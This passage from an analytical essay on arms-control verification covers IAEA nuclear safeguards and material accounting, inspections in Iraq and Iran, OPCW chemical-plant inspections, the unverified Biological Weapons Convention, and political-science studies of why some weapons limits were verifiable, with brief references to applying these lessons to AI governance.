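| Sites open to routine inspection | over 1,300 | about 5,000 | none |
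| Inspectors | a few hundred | about 100 | none |
| Inspections a year | about 3,000 | 200 to 241 | none |
| Yearly budget | about €160 million for safeguards | €80–90 million for all OPCW work | about $2 million for meetings and a small staff |
| Yearly inspections per site | 2.3 | 0.04 to 0.05 | 0 |

Inspectors visit the average chemical site about once every 20 to 25 years and the average nuclear site roughly fifty times as often. Rates vary widely within each industry because both agencies concentrate on the places where a violation would matter most.

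### How much nuclear material matters

The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of nuclear material, not the loss of every gram. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. The IAEA also has timeliness goals, which set how soon it should detect a diversion.

| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
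|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | one month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | one month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | one year |

The goals follow from estimates of how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts. Pure plutonium oxide would take one to three weeks. Spent fuel would take one to three months, because the state would first have to extract the plutonium from highly radioactive fuel. Low-enriched uranium would take three to twelve months, because it needs further enrichment. The agency has relaxed some goals for states where it has found no sign of undeclared material.

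Without seals and cameras, a one-month goal would mean twelve inspections a year, with new measurements each time, at every store that holds 8 kilograms of plutonium. An inspector measures a container once and closes it with a seal that nobody should be able to open or replace without leaving traces. On later visits, inspectors check the seal instead of the contents. Cameras record whether anyone has opened a hatch or moved a cask. Together, seals and cameras provide what the agency calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that lets inspectors keep relying on an old measurement.

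According to Xinhua, the agency maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025, or about 18 seals per site. Andersson Sundén and colleagues analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that international agencies use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other.

### Material accounting and its errors

Inspectors can count the fuel at a typical power reactor because it comes in at most a few hundred large assemblies with serial numbers, and the core stays closed between refuellings. The count shows whether any assemblies are missing, but inspectors also have to check that none is a dummy.

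Counting does not work at plants that dissolve fuel, enrich gas or press powder into pellets. There, inspectors rely on material accounting. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes the paperwork. Each facility submits an itemised list of its nuclear material, with the type, quantity, form and exact location, and the agency compares the list with what its inspectors measure. Over a period, the difference is

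MUF = B + X − Y − E

where B is the amount at the beginning, X is what arrived, Y is what left and E is the amount at the end. MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". With perfect measurements, it would be zero unless somebody had removed material or made a mistake in the books. In practice it is almost never zero, because every measurement has an error and some material sticks to pipes or ends up in waste.

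Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant is designed to extract about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from spent fuel. With a measurement uncertainty of 1 percent, the standard figure for this type of plant, the yearly balance would be uncertain by about 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

If inspectors accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, they should raise an alarm only when more than about 132 kilograms seem to be missing (1.645 × 80). If the state takes 8 kilograms, the chance of an alarm rises from 5 percent to 6 percent. The chance reaches 95 percent only if the state takes about 263 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities. To detect a loss of 8 kilograms with the same reliability, inspectors would have to reduce the uncertainty to about 0.03 percent.

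More frequent balances help if the state takes the plutonium all at once. The plant handles about 667 kilograms a month, so the uncertainty in a monthly balance is 6.7 kilograms, ignoring the error in measuring the stock. A sudden loss of 8 kilograms then has a 33 percent chance of setting off the alarm. But twelve monthly balances, each with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, give a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm a year. A patient state could also take two-thirds of a kilogram each month, which would hardly affect any single balance.

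Inspectors can add up the monthly results to look for such slow losses. How well this works depends on whether the measurement errors are independent. If they are, they partly cancel, and the uncertainty over the year is 6.7 × √12, or about 23 kilograms. If they all come from one badly calibrated instrument, they add up to 80 kilograms again.

In 2003 Japan disclosed that its smaller reprocessing plant at Tokai had recovered 206 kilograms less plutonium than expected over about 25 years. The shortfall was about 3 percent of the total, or 26 significant quantities. Officials later reduced the gap to 59 kilograms, mainly by correcting an underestimate of how much plutonium had gone into waste. There was no evidence of theft, but accounting alone could not have ruled it out.

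The amount of material that passes through a plant can therefore matter more than the number of plants. Inspecting a hundred reactors with sealed fuel takes a lot of travel, but the measurement errors at one large reprocessing plant can be big enough to mask the loss of a bomb's worth of plutonium. Splitting that plant into ten would make such a loss easier to detect. Each smaller plant would handle 800 kilograms a year with an uncertainty of 8 kilograms, and a loss of 8 kilograms at one of them would have a 26 percent chance of setting off its alarm, compared with 6 percent at the single large plant. However, the ten plants together would produce more false alarms.

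At large plants the agency adds cameras, seals, instruments that track the flow of solutions, and inspectors who stay while the plant is running. These measures monitor the routes by which plutonium could leave, so they do not depend on the material balance. Some new reactors may need them too, such as molten-salt reactors, where inspectors could not count fuel assemblies because the fuel is liquid. Madden (2026), in *Viewpoint*, announced a training day on safeguards for new reactor designs at the agency's symposium that year.

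### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq's main nuclear research centre, Tuwaitha, was a declared site. IAEA inspectors visited it about twice a year to check the fuel of its research reactors and found none missing. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors access to any place in Iraq. The inspectors discovered that Iraq had worked on enrichment in buildings at Tuwaitha that earlier inspectors had not entered. They also found that it had been installing equipment at Tarmiya, a site it had never declared.

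Tarmiya housed calutrons, which use large magnets to separate the isotopes of uranium. The United States had used them for the Hiroshima bomb and then given them up because they wasted electricity. The site was large, had a powerful electricity supply and was easy to see by satellite. But it was hard to distinguish from ordinary industry, and American analysts had not recognised it as an enrichment plant before the war, partly because nobody expected a country to choose such an old method.

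After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also started a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel for a single bomb. It intended to finish before inspectors could react, but the war stopped the programme. Inspectors visited about every six months, so they might have discovered the missing fuel too late.

The Additional Protocol of 1997 was mainly a response to the undeclared sites. States that accept it declare their uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of centrifuge parts and the purpose of every building on a nuclear site, as well as their nuclear material. Inspectors may demand "complementary access" to resolve doubts, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting. Such access would have covered the other buildings at Tuwaitha.

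Inspectors also began taking environmental samples. They wipe surfaces with a cotton cloth, and laboratories measure the isotopes in single particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across. Natural uranium contains 0.7 percent uranium-235, so a particle with 20 or 60 percent must come from enrichment. The particles spread easily and are hard to clean up completely, so inspectors may still find them at a plant that handled uranium years ago.

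The method worked in Iran in 2019 and 2020, when inspectors used complementary access at Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, which Iran had not declared as nuclear sites, and the IAEA found man-made uranium particles at all three. But someone must first choose which building to inspect, because a swipe sample can reveal an activity only from within a few metres, while a seismometer can detect activity thousands of kilometres away. In the case of Turquzabad, Israel had publicly accused Iran in 2018 of storing nuclear equipment there.

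A particle can also have an innocent or less serious origin. When inspectors found highly enriched uranium at Iranian centrifuge sites in 2003, Iran said it had bought contaminated second-hand parts abroad. Samples from Pakistan, where the parts came from, later supported this explanation for most of the particles.

The agency also uses satellite images and public information to decide where to look. It acquired more than 2,800 satellite images in 2025. Krawec describes a database that collects news, company announcements, scientific articles and social media posts twice a day. Software tags each item by country and estimates its relevance, and analysts then confirm or discard it. The agency compares this material with what states declare and what inspectors find. An inconsistency among the three can point to an undeclared site that no inspector would have come across.

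States can refuse the Additional Protocol, though more than 140 have brought it into force. Many states with little nuclear material also have a small quantities protocol, which exempts them from most inspections. The IAEA said in 2025 that it can no longer draw a conclusion about the compliance of states that still use the original text of the small quantities protocol, because it has so few ways to check.

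### Iran's unaccounted-for uranium

Before June 2025, inspectors were at Iranian nuclear facilities almost every day. The IAEA calculated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Then Israel and the United States bombed the main enrichment sites, and Iran stopped giving inspectors access to them.

Inspectors could still visit some undamaged sites under an arrangement made in Cairo that September. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* lists the Bushehr power plant and a research reactor in Tehran among them. But Iran did not give the agency the special report on its uranium that was required after the attacks. In February 2026, the month a new war broke out, the IAEA stopped all field verification in Iran (IAEA, 2026). Its inspectors returned to Bushehr in September 2026, but not to the other key facilities.

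By mid-November 2026 the agency could not verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kilograms, or of another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted some declared material, but this is not evidence that Iran had done so. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in June that the "widespread impression" was that the stock was still near Isfahan, where it had been before the bombing.

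The 440.9 kilograms contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. The timeliness goal for this material is one month, but inspectors had been unable to check it for 17 months. Financial Express' *Where is Iran's enriched uranium?* explains that inspectors have lost continuity of knowledge, meaning they can no longer establish how material has moved, where it is or what state it is in, because monitoring has been interrupted for too long.

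Seals and cameras save inspectors work only while the record is unbroken. If inspectors return, they will have to find and measure the uranium again, and some of it may be under rubble or have leaked from damaged containers. One significant quantity corresponds to about 42 kilograms of this uranium, so inspectors would have to account for more than 90 percent of the stock to rule out that a significant quantity is missing. Iran could be unable to show them that much even if it had hidden nothing. It could also have hidden some of the uranium and claim that the bombs destroyed it, and inspectors might not be able to tell the difference.

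Iran also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025. Inspectors were due to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing began, and have never seen it. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that the agency does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. In September 2026 the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council. Iran says it cannot discuss a return of inspectors while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear sites. It has also accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes.

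The agency's accounts were good until mid-2025, when it lost access. The small number of sites and the frequent inspections did not protect its knowledge from that loss.

### Chemical plants

The chemical industry has many more sites than the nuclear industry, and most of them could not easily make a weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore lists chemicals in three schedules by risk and puts most other organic chemical plants in a fourth category. The table gives the approximate number of sites open to inspection and the usual number of inspections before the pandemic.

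| Category | Example | Sites | Inspections a year | Inspections per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | sarin, mustard gas | under 30 | 11 | 0.4 |
| Schedule 2 | thiodiglycol, used in inks and mustard gas | 200 | 42 | 0.2 |
| Schedule 3 | phosgene, used in plastics | 400 | 19 | 0.05 |
| Other plants | makers of many organic chemicals | over 4,000 | 169 | 0.04 |

Schedule 1 lists the weapons and their closest ingredients, which states may make only in small amounts for purposes such as medicine and testing protective equipment. Only 24 states have declared Schedule 1 facilities, according to the OPCW (2025), and all the facilities are open to inspection.

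In the other categories, a site becomes open to inspection when its yearly output passes a threshold. India's national authority for the convention, the NACWC, lists thresholds of 10 kilograms to 10 tonnes in Schedule 2, depending on the chemical, and 200 tonnes in Schedule 3 and at other plants. These are generally ten times the amounts at which a company must declare the site, so the OPCW knows about many sites that it cannot routinely inspect.

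Every state reports on the past year and announces most of its plans for the next. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* gives the deadlines as 90 days after the end of the year for past activities and 60 days before the start of the next for plans involving Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals. States also report national totals, including imports and exports, so the OPCW can compare one country's exports with another's imports. The figures often disagree, usually because countries record trade differently, so the comparison is much less precise than nuclear accounting.

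The fourth category includes many plants that make simple bulk products and could make little else. It also includes factories that switch between small batches of different products, such as pesticides or drugs. Factories that work with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine are of particular interest because nerve agents contain phosphorus, often with fluorine or sulphur.

The OPCW uses software to run a weighted lottery that picks which of these plants to inspect. The convention lists three factors to consider: a fair geographical spread, what is known about each plant, and proposals from member states. Members never agreed on how to use the proposals, so the software uses only the first two. It draws a country, then a plant in that country, and gives plants with more worrying characteristics a higher chance of selection.

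The convention also caps how many inspections of Schedule 3 sites and other plants a country must accept each year. The limit is three plus 5 percent of the country's declared sites in these two categories, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 20 sites may have to accept four inspections, equal to 20 percent of its sites. With 100 sites the limit is eight, or 8 percent, and with 1,000 sites it is 20, or 2 percent. The cap keeps large chemical industries from being inspected constantly, but it also makes a violation easiest to hide in a country with many plants. The 15 percent quota for tank units in Europe did not have this effect, because the number of inspections rose in proportion to the number of units.

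In both 2024 and 2025, 130 of the 200 planned inspections were for the fourth category. If one of 4,300 plants were in violation and the lottery were unweighted, inspectors would have a 3 percent chance of visiting it in a year and a 26 percent chance over ten years. By the earlier deterrence formula, a 3 percent chance is enough to deter a violation only if the violator would lose at least 32 times as much as it would gain. Inspectors also give five days' notice and stay for one day, so a visit might not expose the violation.

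The inspections are weak protection against a single hidden batch, but a government that wants an arsenal must also hide large amounts of ingredients, some of which are on the schedules, and places to fill and store munitions. Weighted selection also makes inspectors more likely to visit the plants best suited to its purpose. The inspections probably discourage the use of declared civilian plants for large-scale production but do little about a small secret workshop.

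### Why nobody has used a challenge inspection

Under the convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, including undeclared sites. The accused state has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. In almost thirty years, no state has ever requested a challenge inspection.

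One reason is that a government must publicly accuse another and may have to reveal how it got its information. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser is embarrassed and the accused state looks innocent. They could easily find nothing, because they may have to wait up to 108 hours after arriving in the country before they get inside the site. The host can also shroud equipment and negotiate over which rooms the inspectors enter.

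Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states do not invoke challenge inspections for political reasons when the violator has a great power as its patron. Syria fits this explanation because Russia protected Bashar al-Assad's government. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared 27 sites. OPCW staff kept finding gaps in the declaration, but member states relied on years of consultations and special investigations instead of invoking a challenge inspection. After Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW suspected there were more than 100 sites.

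The IAEA can request a "special inspection" at an undeclared place. It did so in North Korea in 1993, after samples showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Defenders of challenge inspections say that the threat of one is enough to deter violations, so a lack of inspections may be a sign of success. That is possible, but the Syrian case makes it doubtful. A state has little to fear if it expects nobody to request an inspection. For a future agreement on AI, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that anomalies in monitoring data trigger inspections automatically, so that no state has to accuse another. The United States and Britain initially wanted a similar rule for nuclear tests.

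### Why biology has no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification, so the same bacterium can be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons programme. A state can use the same fermenters, freeze-dryers and filters to make vaccines, enzymes, animal feed or weapons, and can clean them within hours.

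Material accounting does not work for biological agents because they grow. A bacterium that divides every half hour would, with unlimited food, produce 2^48 or about 280 trillion descendants in a day. A state can lose or destroy its whole stock and replace it from a vial, so inspectors learn little from the loss of a given amount, and there is no biological equivalent of the "significant quantity" used in nuclear safeguards.

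The number of possible sites is also very large. The world had only about 50 laboratories of the highest safety level in 2023, but a biological weapons programme does not need one. Hospitals, universities, drug companies, breweries and food factories have some of the necessary skills or equipment. In a Pentagon project called Bacchus around 2000, a team bought ordinary commercial equipment without raising suspicion, built a small plant in Nevada and made about a kilogram of a harmless substitute for anthrax.

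Much larger programmes have stayed hidden too. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons at dozens of sites. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Outsiders learned the scale of the programme mainly from defectors, beginning in 1989.

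UN inspectors in Iraq visited the Al Hakam plant from 1991. Iraq said the plant made animal feed, and for several years the visits did not prove otherwise. The inspectors made progress when they learned from import records that Iraq had bought about 40 tonnes of growth medium, the food for bacteria, while its hospitals needed perhaps 200 kilograms a year. Iraq could not explain where much of it had gone, and in 1995 it admitted that it had made biological weapons, including at Al Hakam. Accounting for ingredients, rather than the product, helped uncover the program, but these inspectors had far more rights than any ordinary treaty would give them.

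### The failed protocol and the current talks

Between 1995 and 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol to add verification. States would have declared biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories, vaccine plants and some other facilities. A new organisation would have visited a random selection of them, asked states to clarify doubtful declarations, and investigated suspected violations and unusual outbreaks.

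In July 2001 the United States rejected the roughly 200-page draft protocol. It argued that violators would escape detection by using undeclared sites or cleaning up before a visit. It also feared that foreign inspectors would learn about its defences against biological attack and its drug companies' trade secrets. A strain or production method can be worth a great deal and is easy to copy once somebody has seen it.

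False alarms were another problem. Suppose one of 1,000 declared sites is in violation, and a visit has a 50 percent chance of raising suspicion at that site and a 5 percent chance at an innocent one. A hundred random visits a year would then raise about five false suspicions, but would have only a 5 percent chance of exposing the violation. Operators of the innocent sites under suspicion would have to reveal more about their work to show that they were complying.

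Supporters, including most European governments, argued that a violator would have to keep its story consistent across declarations, visits and staff interviews, and could no longer safely use a large civilian plant as cover. They did not claim that visits would find every weapon. They also pointed out that chemical companies had learned to protect their secrets during inspections, and that several countries had held practice visits at biological sites without serious trouble.

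Some critics thought the draft was too weak, partly because negotiators had limited the visits to satisfy industry and the United States. Several developing countries had wanted more trade in biological technology and an end to Western export controls in return for inspections. The American refusal ended the negotiations, but others were also still dissatisfied with the text.

The American case was strong on undeclared sites, because Bacchus and the Soviet programme suggest that random visits to declared sites would have missed much of what mattered. It was weaker on declared sites, since Al Hakam was a large plant whose civilian cover story was eventually shown to be false. The protocol's value therefore depended on how much one valued forcing a violator out of its best facilities, and on whether a clean record of visits would have made other governments complacent.

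In 2022 members set up a working group to consider verification again, along with scientific advice and international cooperation. It aimed to finish by the end of 2025, but its discussions continued into 2026. Every decision needs consensus. Russia and many developing countries want a legally binding agreement, while the United States has long doubted that compliance could be verified. Trust is also low. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, and the UN Security Council rejected its request for an investigation.

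Supporters of new talks say that the technology has changed since 2001. Cheap genetic sequencing can identify traces of organisms in a sample, and computers can compare trade data, publications and satellite images. In September 2025 President Trump promised to lead work on an AI system to verify the Biological Weapons Convention. *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention* (Lopez Conte, 2026) reports on meetings about such tools and about how members could get scientific advice. Better sequencing would help inspectors already inside a building much more than it would help them choose which building to inspect. A legitimate vaccine laboratory may also contain the same organisms as a weapons plant.

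The range of things to verify is growing. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) warns that biological innovation may outpace efforts to prevent a catastrophe. Khotcholava argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (2026) that new measures must also cover threats to agriculture and to materiel, such as military equipment. The list of relevant sites would then have to include laboratories that work on crop diseases or on microbes that break down materials, many of which have never handled a human pathogen.

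## Do site numbers and visibility explain which limits were verified?

The treaties described so far mostly fit the idea that limits are easier to verify when sites are few and the activity is highly visible, but a handful of famous cases can fit many explanations. Political scientists have compared larger numbers of weapons and agreements, and their results suggest that visibility helps explain which weapons governments could agree to limit at a given time, while politics better explains when they agreed and how long the inspections lasted. Researchers have tested the effect of site numbers less well, because they have mostly measured how widely a technology is used instead.

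### What monitors need and what they learn

Almost every military technology also has civilian uses. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that two features of a technology affect whether governments can limit its military use. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use. If it is low, monitors need more information from spies or inspectors. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If it is high, an inspector checking one weapon can learn about many others.

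They judge distinguishability by whether a technology's military and civilian versions look different, are made differently and appear in different places, and by how long it takes to convert one into the other. They judge integration by the technology's range of uses and its cost, since cheap technologies spread. Technologies that are hard to distinguish and widely used are in what they call a "dead zone". Monitors would need intrusive inspections to verify limits on these technologies, and governments would refuse such inspections because of what they would reveal.

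How easily a weapon can be distinguished from civilian goods is only part of what makes it visible. A missile on a military truck is easy to distinguish from a civilian rocket, but satellites can still fail to count it. Vaynman and Volpe treat such problems as separate from their theory. They note that tanks and combat aircraft needed inspections because they are mobile or small, even though nobody would mistake them for civilian goods.

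Integration is related to the number of sites, because a widely used technology is usually present in many places, but the two make verification harder in different ways. More sites can mean more visits, while higher integration means that inspectors learn more from each visit. The civil nuclear industry has over 1,300 sites, but its inspectors learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. By contrast, the owner of a presidential palace may not want inspectors to visit that single site even once. Total exposure is roughly the number of visits times what inspectors learn from each, so a small inspection quota can make a long list of sites acceptable.

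Inspectors in Germany after the First World War faced both problems. The country had 7,000 factories, and many could make both military and civilian goods. The firm Rhein-Metall disguised its artillery production as railway development. Vaynman and Volpe report that inspectors had to make repeated surprise visits to check that factories had not secretly resumed making weapons. Germany could not refuse these inspections because it had lost the war.

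### Twenty-four technologies

To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe listed the 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms since about 1760. They left out components, means of production and anything else that cannot be a weapon by itself. They split some technologies into periods because their features had changed, which made 29 episodes. They then rated each episode high or low on distinguishability and on military and civilian integration, and studied any attempts to negotiate limits.

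The table shows how many episodes fall into each group and how many produced an agreement.

| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | 2 episodes, 2 agreements (long-range rockets since 1970, early space technology) | 16 episodes, 16 agreements, 3 of them imposed on defeated countries (including warships, tanks, aircraft) |
| Hard to distinguish | 6 episodes, 3 agreements (including nuclear and chemical technology) | 5 episodes, 1 agreement (cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, space technology since 1970, biotechnology since 1953) |

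The only agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification. Vaynman and Volpe find strong support for their theory in 23 episodes, moderate support in one, neutral results in five and evidence against it in none.

Episodes in the dead zone ended without an agreement much more often than the rest. Of the 29 episodes, seven produced no agreement, and four of those seven are in the dead zone. If the seven were distributed at random among the 29, four or more would fall in the dead zone less than 1 percent of the time.

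That calculation overstates the evidence, because the episodes are not independent. The treaty on conventional forces in Europe covered tanks, artillery, aircraft and helicopters, so one negotiation counts towards four technologies. The ratings also depend on judgement, because researchers following the codebook weigh the attributes by their importance in each case, without a numerical rule, and may already know how the negotiations ended.

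The results table gives chemical technology and modern biotechnology the same ratings: hard to distinguish, narrow military use and wide civilian use. Yet it puts biotechnology in the dead zone and chemical technology in the group with better prospects. This matches what happened, since only the chemical treaty has inspectors. If chemical technology were in the dead zone too, its inspections would be evidence against the theory.

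Some outcomes could hardly have counted against the theory. It predicts "modest" prospects for technologies that are hard to distinguish but narrowly used, so both the failed missile talks of the 1960s and the successful chemical treaty count as strong support. The lack of an agreement counts as strong support for motor vehicles but as neutral for hypersonic vehicles, because other factors made a limit on them unattractive. For machine guns and conventional explosives, agreements without inspections count as strong support on the reasoning that governments wanted to protect secrets, though they may also have cared too little to check.

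### Satellites that could be weapons

The case studies are better evidence than the totals, because they include documents in which officials explained their reasons. Early satellites were simple and had few uses, and American intelligence agencies were confident they could identify a Soviet bomb in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 therefore banned bombs in orbit without providing for verification.

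By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite and repair it could also sabotage it. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to agree to limit anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems, and the Americans refused because they considered it civilian. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify because systems built for other missions could also attack satellites. The administration added that the information disclosed by cooperative measures could create "an unacceptable risk".

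The two governments signed SALT II in June 1979, while the first round of anti-satellite talks was failing, and the INF Treaty in 1987, when the last round was making no progress. General hostility therefore can't explain why they agreed on missiles but not on anti-satellite weapons. But they may also have valued the two limits differently, and the Americans clearly did not want to give up the shuttle.

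Nuclear power plants were just as hard to judge from outside. An American official wrote in 1967 that other countries could often locate nuclear facilities, but that "what goes on in those facilities is usually impossible to determine without inspection". West Germany worried that Soviet inspectors would steal its nuclear technology, but it did not mention risks to its armed forces, and it eventually accepted inspections. Vaynman and Volpe take this as a sign that governments tolerate intrusive visits when the inspected industry is isolated from other secrets.

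Two papers co-written by Jane Vaynman give different explanations for why talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964 while SALT I succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe credit a change in the rockets. By 1962 American analysts had identified the main Soviet space launch facilities, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles. By 1971 its missiles were in silos, its space rockets were larger, and analysts could easily tell them apart.

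The two explanations concern detectability and distinguishability, which improved in the same years, so this case cannot separate their effects. The 1962 estimate suggests that finding launch sites was not the main obstacle. But SALT I also required a reliable count of silos across a huge country, which better satellites made much easier.

### Transparency and security

Arms races are expensive, so two rivals should both be better off if they agreed on the outcome and saved the money. Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals rarely do this because a country that lets the other side check its compliance might reveal too much. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain the lack of agreements, because a country could prove its compliance by letting the other side look.

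The model has two states. One can secretly spend money on developing weapons, but the effort may fail. The other can respond with war, sanctions or weapons of its own. They can instead make a deal in which the first state doesn't arm and the second offers it better terms in their dispute. The first state also decides whether to admit monitors. Monitors make secret arming easier to detect, but what they learn may improve the second state's chances in a war.

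A deal must make detection likely enough that secret arming is not worth the risk, without revealing so much that the second state would rather attack than keep the deal. Suppose deterring secret arming requires a 60 percent chance of detection, and outside intelligence provides 30 percent. A deal is possible if inspections can raise the chance to 75 percent without exposing the first state to attack, but not if they can safely raise it only to 50 percent. If outside intelligence alone provided 60 percent, the states could agree without inspections.

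In the model, inspections must be more intrusive to have the same chance of detecting items that are small, spread over many sites or similar to civilian goods. Coe and Vaynman give the example of nuclear weapons. Inspectors could check a ban on producing nuclear material at a few large civilian plants, but a ban on turning the material into weapons could require visits to many military bases, where the work is small-scale and looks like ordinary explosives testing.

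The model also implies that if monitoring revealed nothing else of military value, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. That seems too strong, because it assumes that enough access can always produce enough certainty, which is doubtful for biological weapons. The basic model leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of them would not change the results much, but deals become harder to sustain as the rate rises. They show in an appendix that the main results hold when both states can arm.

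### Iraq, Britain and the INF Treaty

Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear for his own safety. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam, so inspectors investigating the concealment would also learn about his security. Almost all the obstructed visits involved that office or his palaces. High-level American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

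Other scholars, including Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, argue that inspections could not have proved that Iraq had no programme. Coe and Vaynman reply that inspectors could in principle have watched every possible facility, and that an American-led survey reached a clear answer after the invasion. But that survey took place in an occupied country whose government had fallen, so it is weak evidence of what inspectors could have established before the war.

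Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could follow a ship that took years to build. They failed to limit armies and air forces. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers, so France insisted on inspections. Britain refused because its stocks of war material were dangerously low; the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to defend France against Germany, and inspectors would have revealed how little it could do to keep that promise.

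In the first INF talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. In the second round it proposed permanent monitoring at one factory, with a sensor that would identify banned missiles without revealing the design of other missiles. Soviet political leaders also concluded that their generals were using secrecy more to hide waste and incompetence than to hide military strength.

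The missiles had hardly changed, so the new inspection procedure and the leaders' new judgement explain the different outcome. The procedure supports Coe and Vaynman's argument. The change in judgement is harder for their argument to explain, because it suggests that the security risk depends partly on who is in power. They argue that domestic opponents can block agreements only because the inspections they demand really are dangerous. But governments that do not want a deal can also use espionage as an excuse, and the documents may not show whether their concern was real.

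Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes the cases important, but it doesn't establish that the trade-off caused that much spending, because Coe and Vaynman chose the settings for their variety and some of the negotiations may have failed for other reasons.

### What the Uppsala database shows

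The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University has a database of the verification rules written into treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues analysed its 99 compliance mechanisms, which come from treaties dated 1959 to 2015, at a two-day research event in April 2026. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time, and international institutions supplied the inspectors 4.9 percent of the time. In treaties with more parties, international institutions supplied the inspectors 47.4 percent of the time.

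This is partly because 190 countries form 17,955 pairs, far too many for each pair to arrange its own inspections. An institution can also send the same inspectors to every country, and its findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. Institutions also use remote monitoring more often, perhaps because cameras and seals let a small staff cover many sites. But a few large agencies, such as the IAEA, could account for much of the difference.

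Andersson Sundén and colleagues also report that all ten promises not to interfere with national technical means, and all seven bans on concealment, are in treaties between two countries. This is hard to reconcile with the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which had more than 20 parties and also banned such interference. Their database may leave out that treaty or classify it differently, so the finding needs checking.

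In *Trust but Quantify*, a second team at the event (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure how demanding verification is by scoring 31 agreements from 0 to 100. The score depends most on the number of mechanisms and the depth of access. It also includes the independence of inspectors, whether inspections start automatically, the rules on national technical means, and how many phases of a weapon's life the agreement covers.

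| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.7 |
| New START | 56.8 |
| INF Treaty | 53.7 |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | 48.8 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.4 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.8 |

Treaties on high-risk weapons scored 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk ones, but there were many exceptions, which Wan and colleagues attribute to politics. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks from each other.

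We can't tell from the scores whether visibility matters, because a low score can have opposite causes. The naval treaties between the world wars had no inspections because battleships were easy to see, while the Biological Weapons Convention has none partly because violations are so hard to find. The strictest rules should appear between these extremes, where outside monitoring is insufficient but inspections can still work. The high scores for missile treaties fit this pattern. The weights behind the scores are also a matter of choice, and Wan and colleagues built a tool that lets users change them and see how the rankings shift.

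### Do politics come first?

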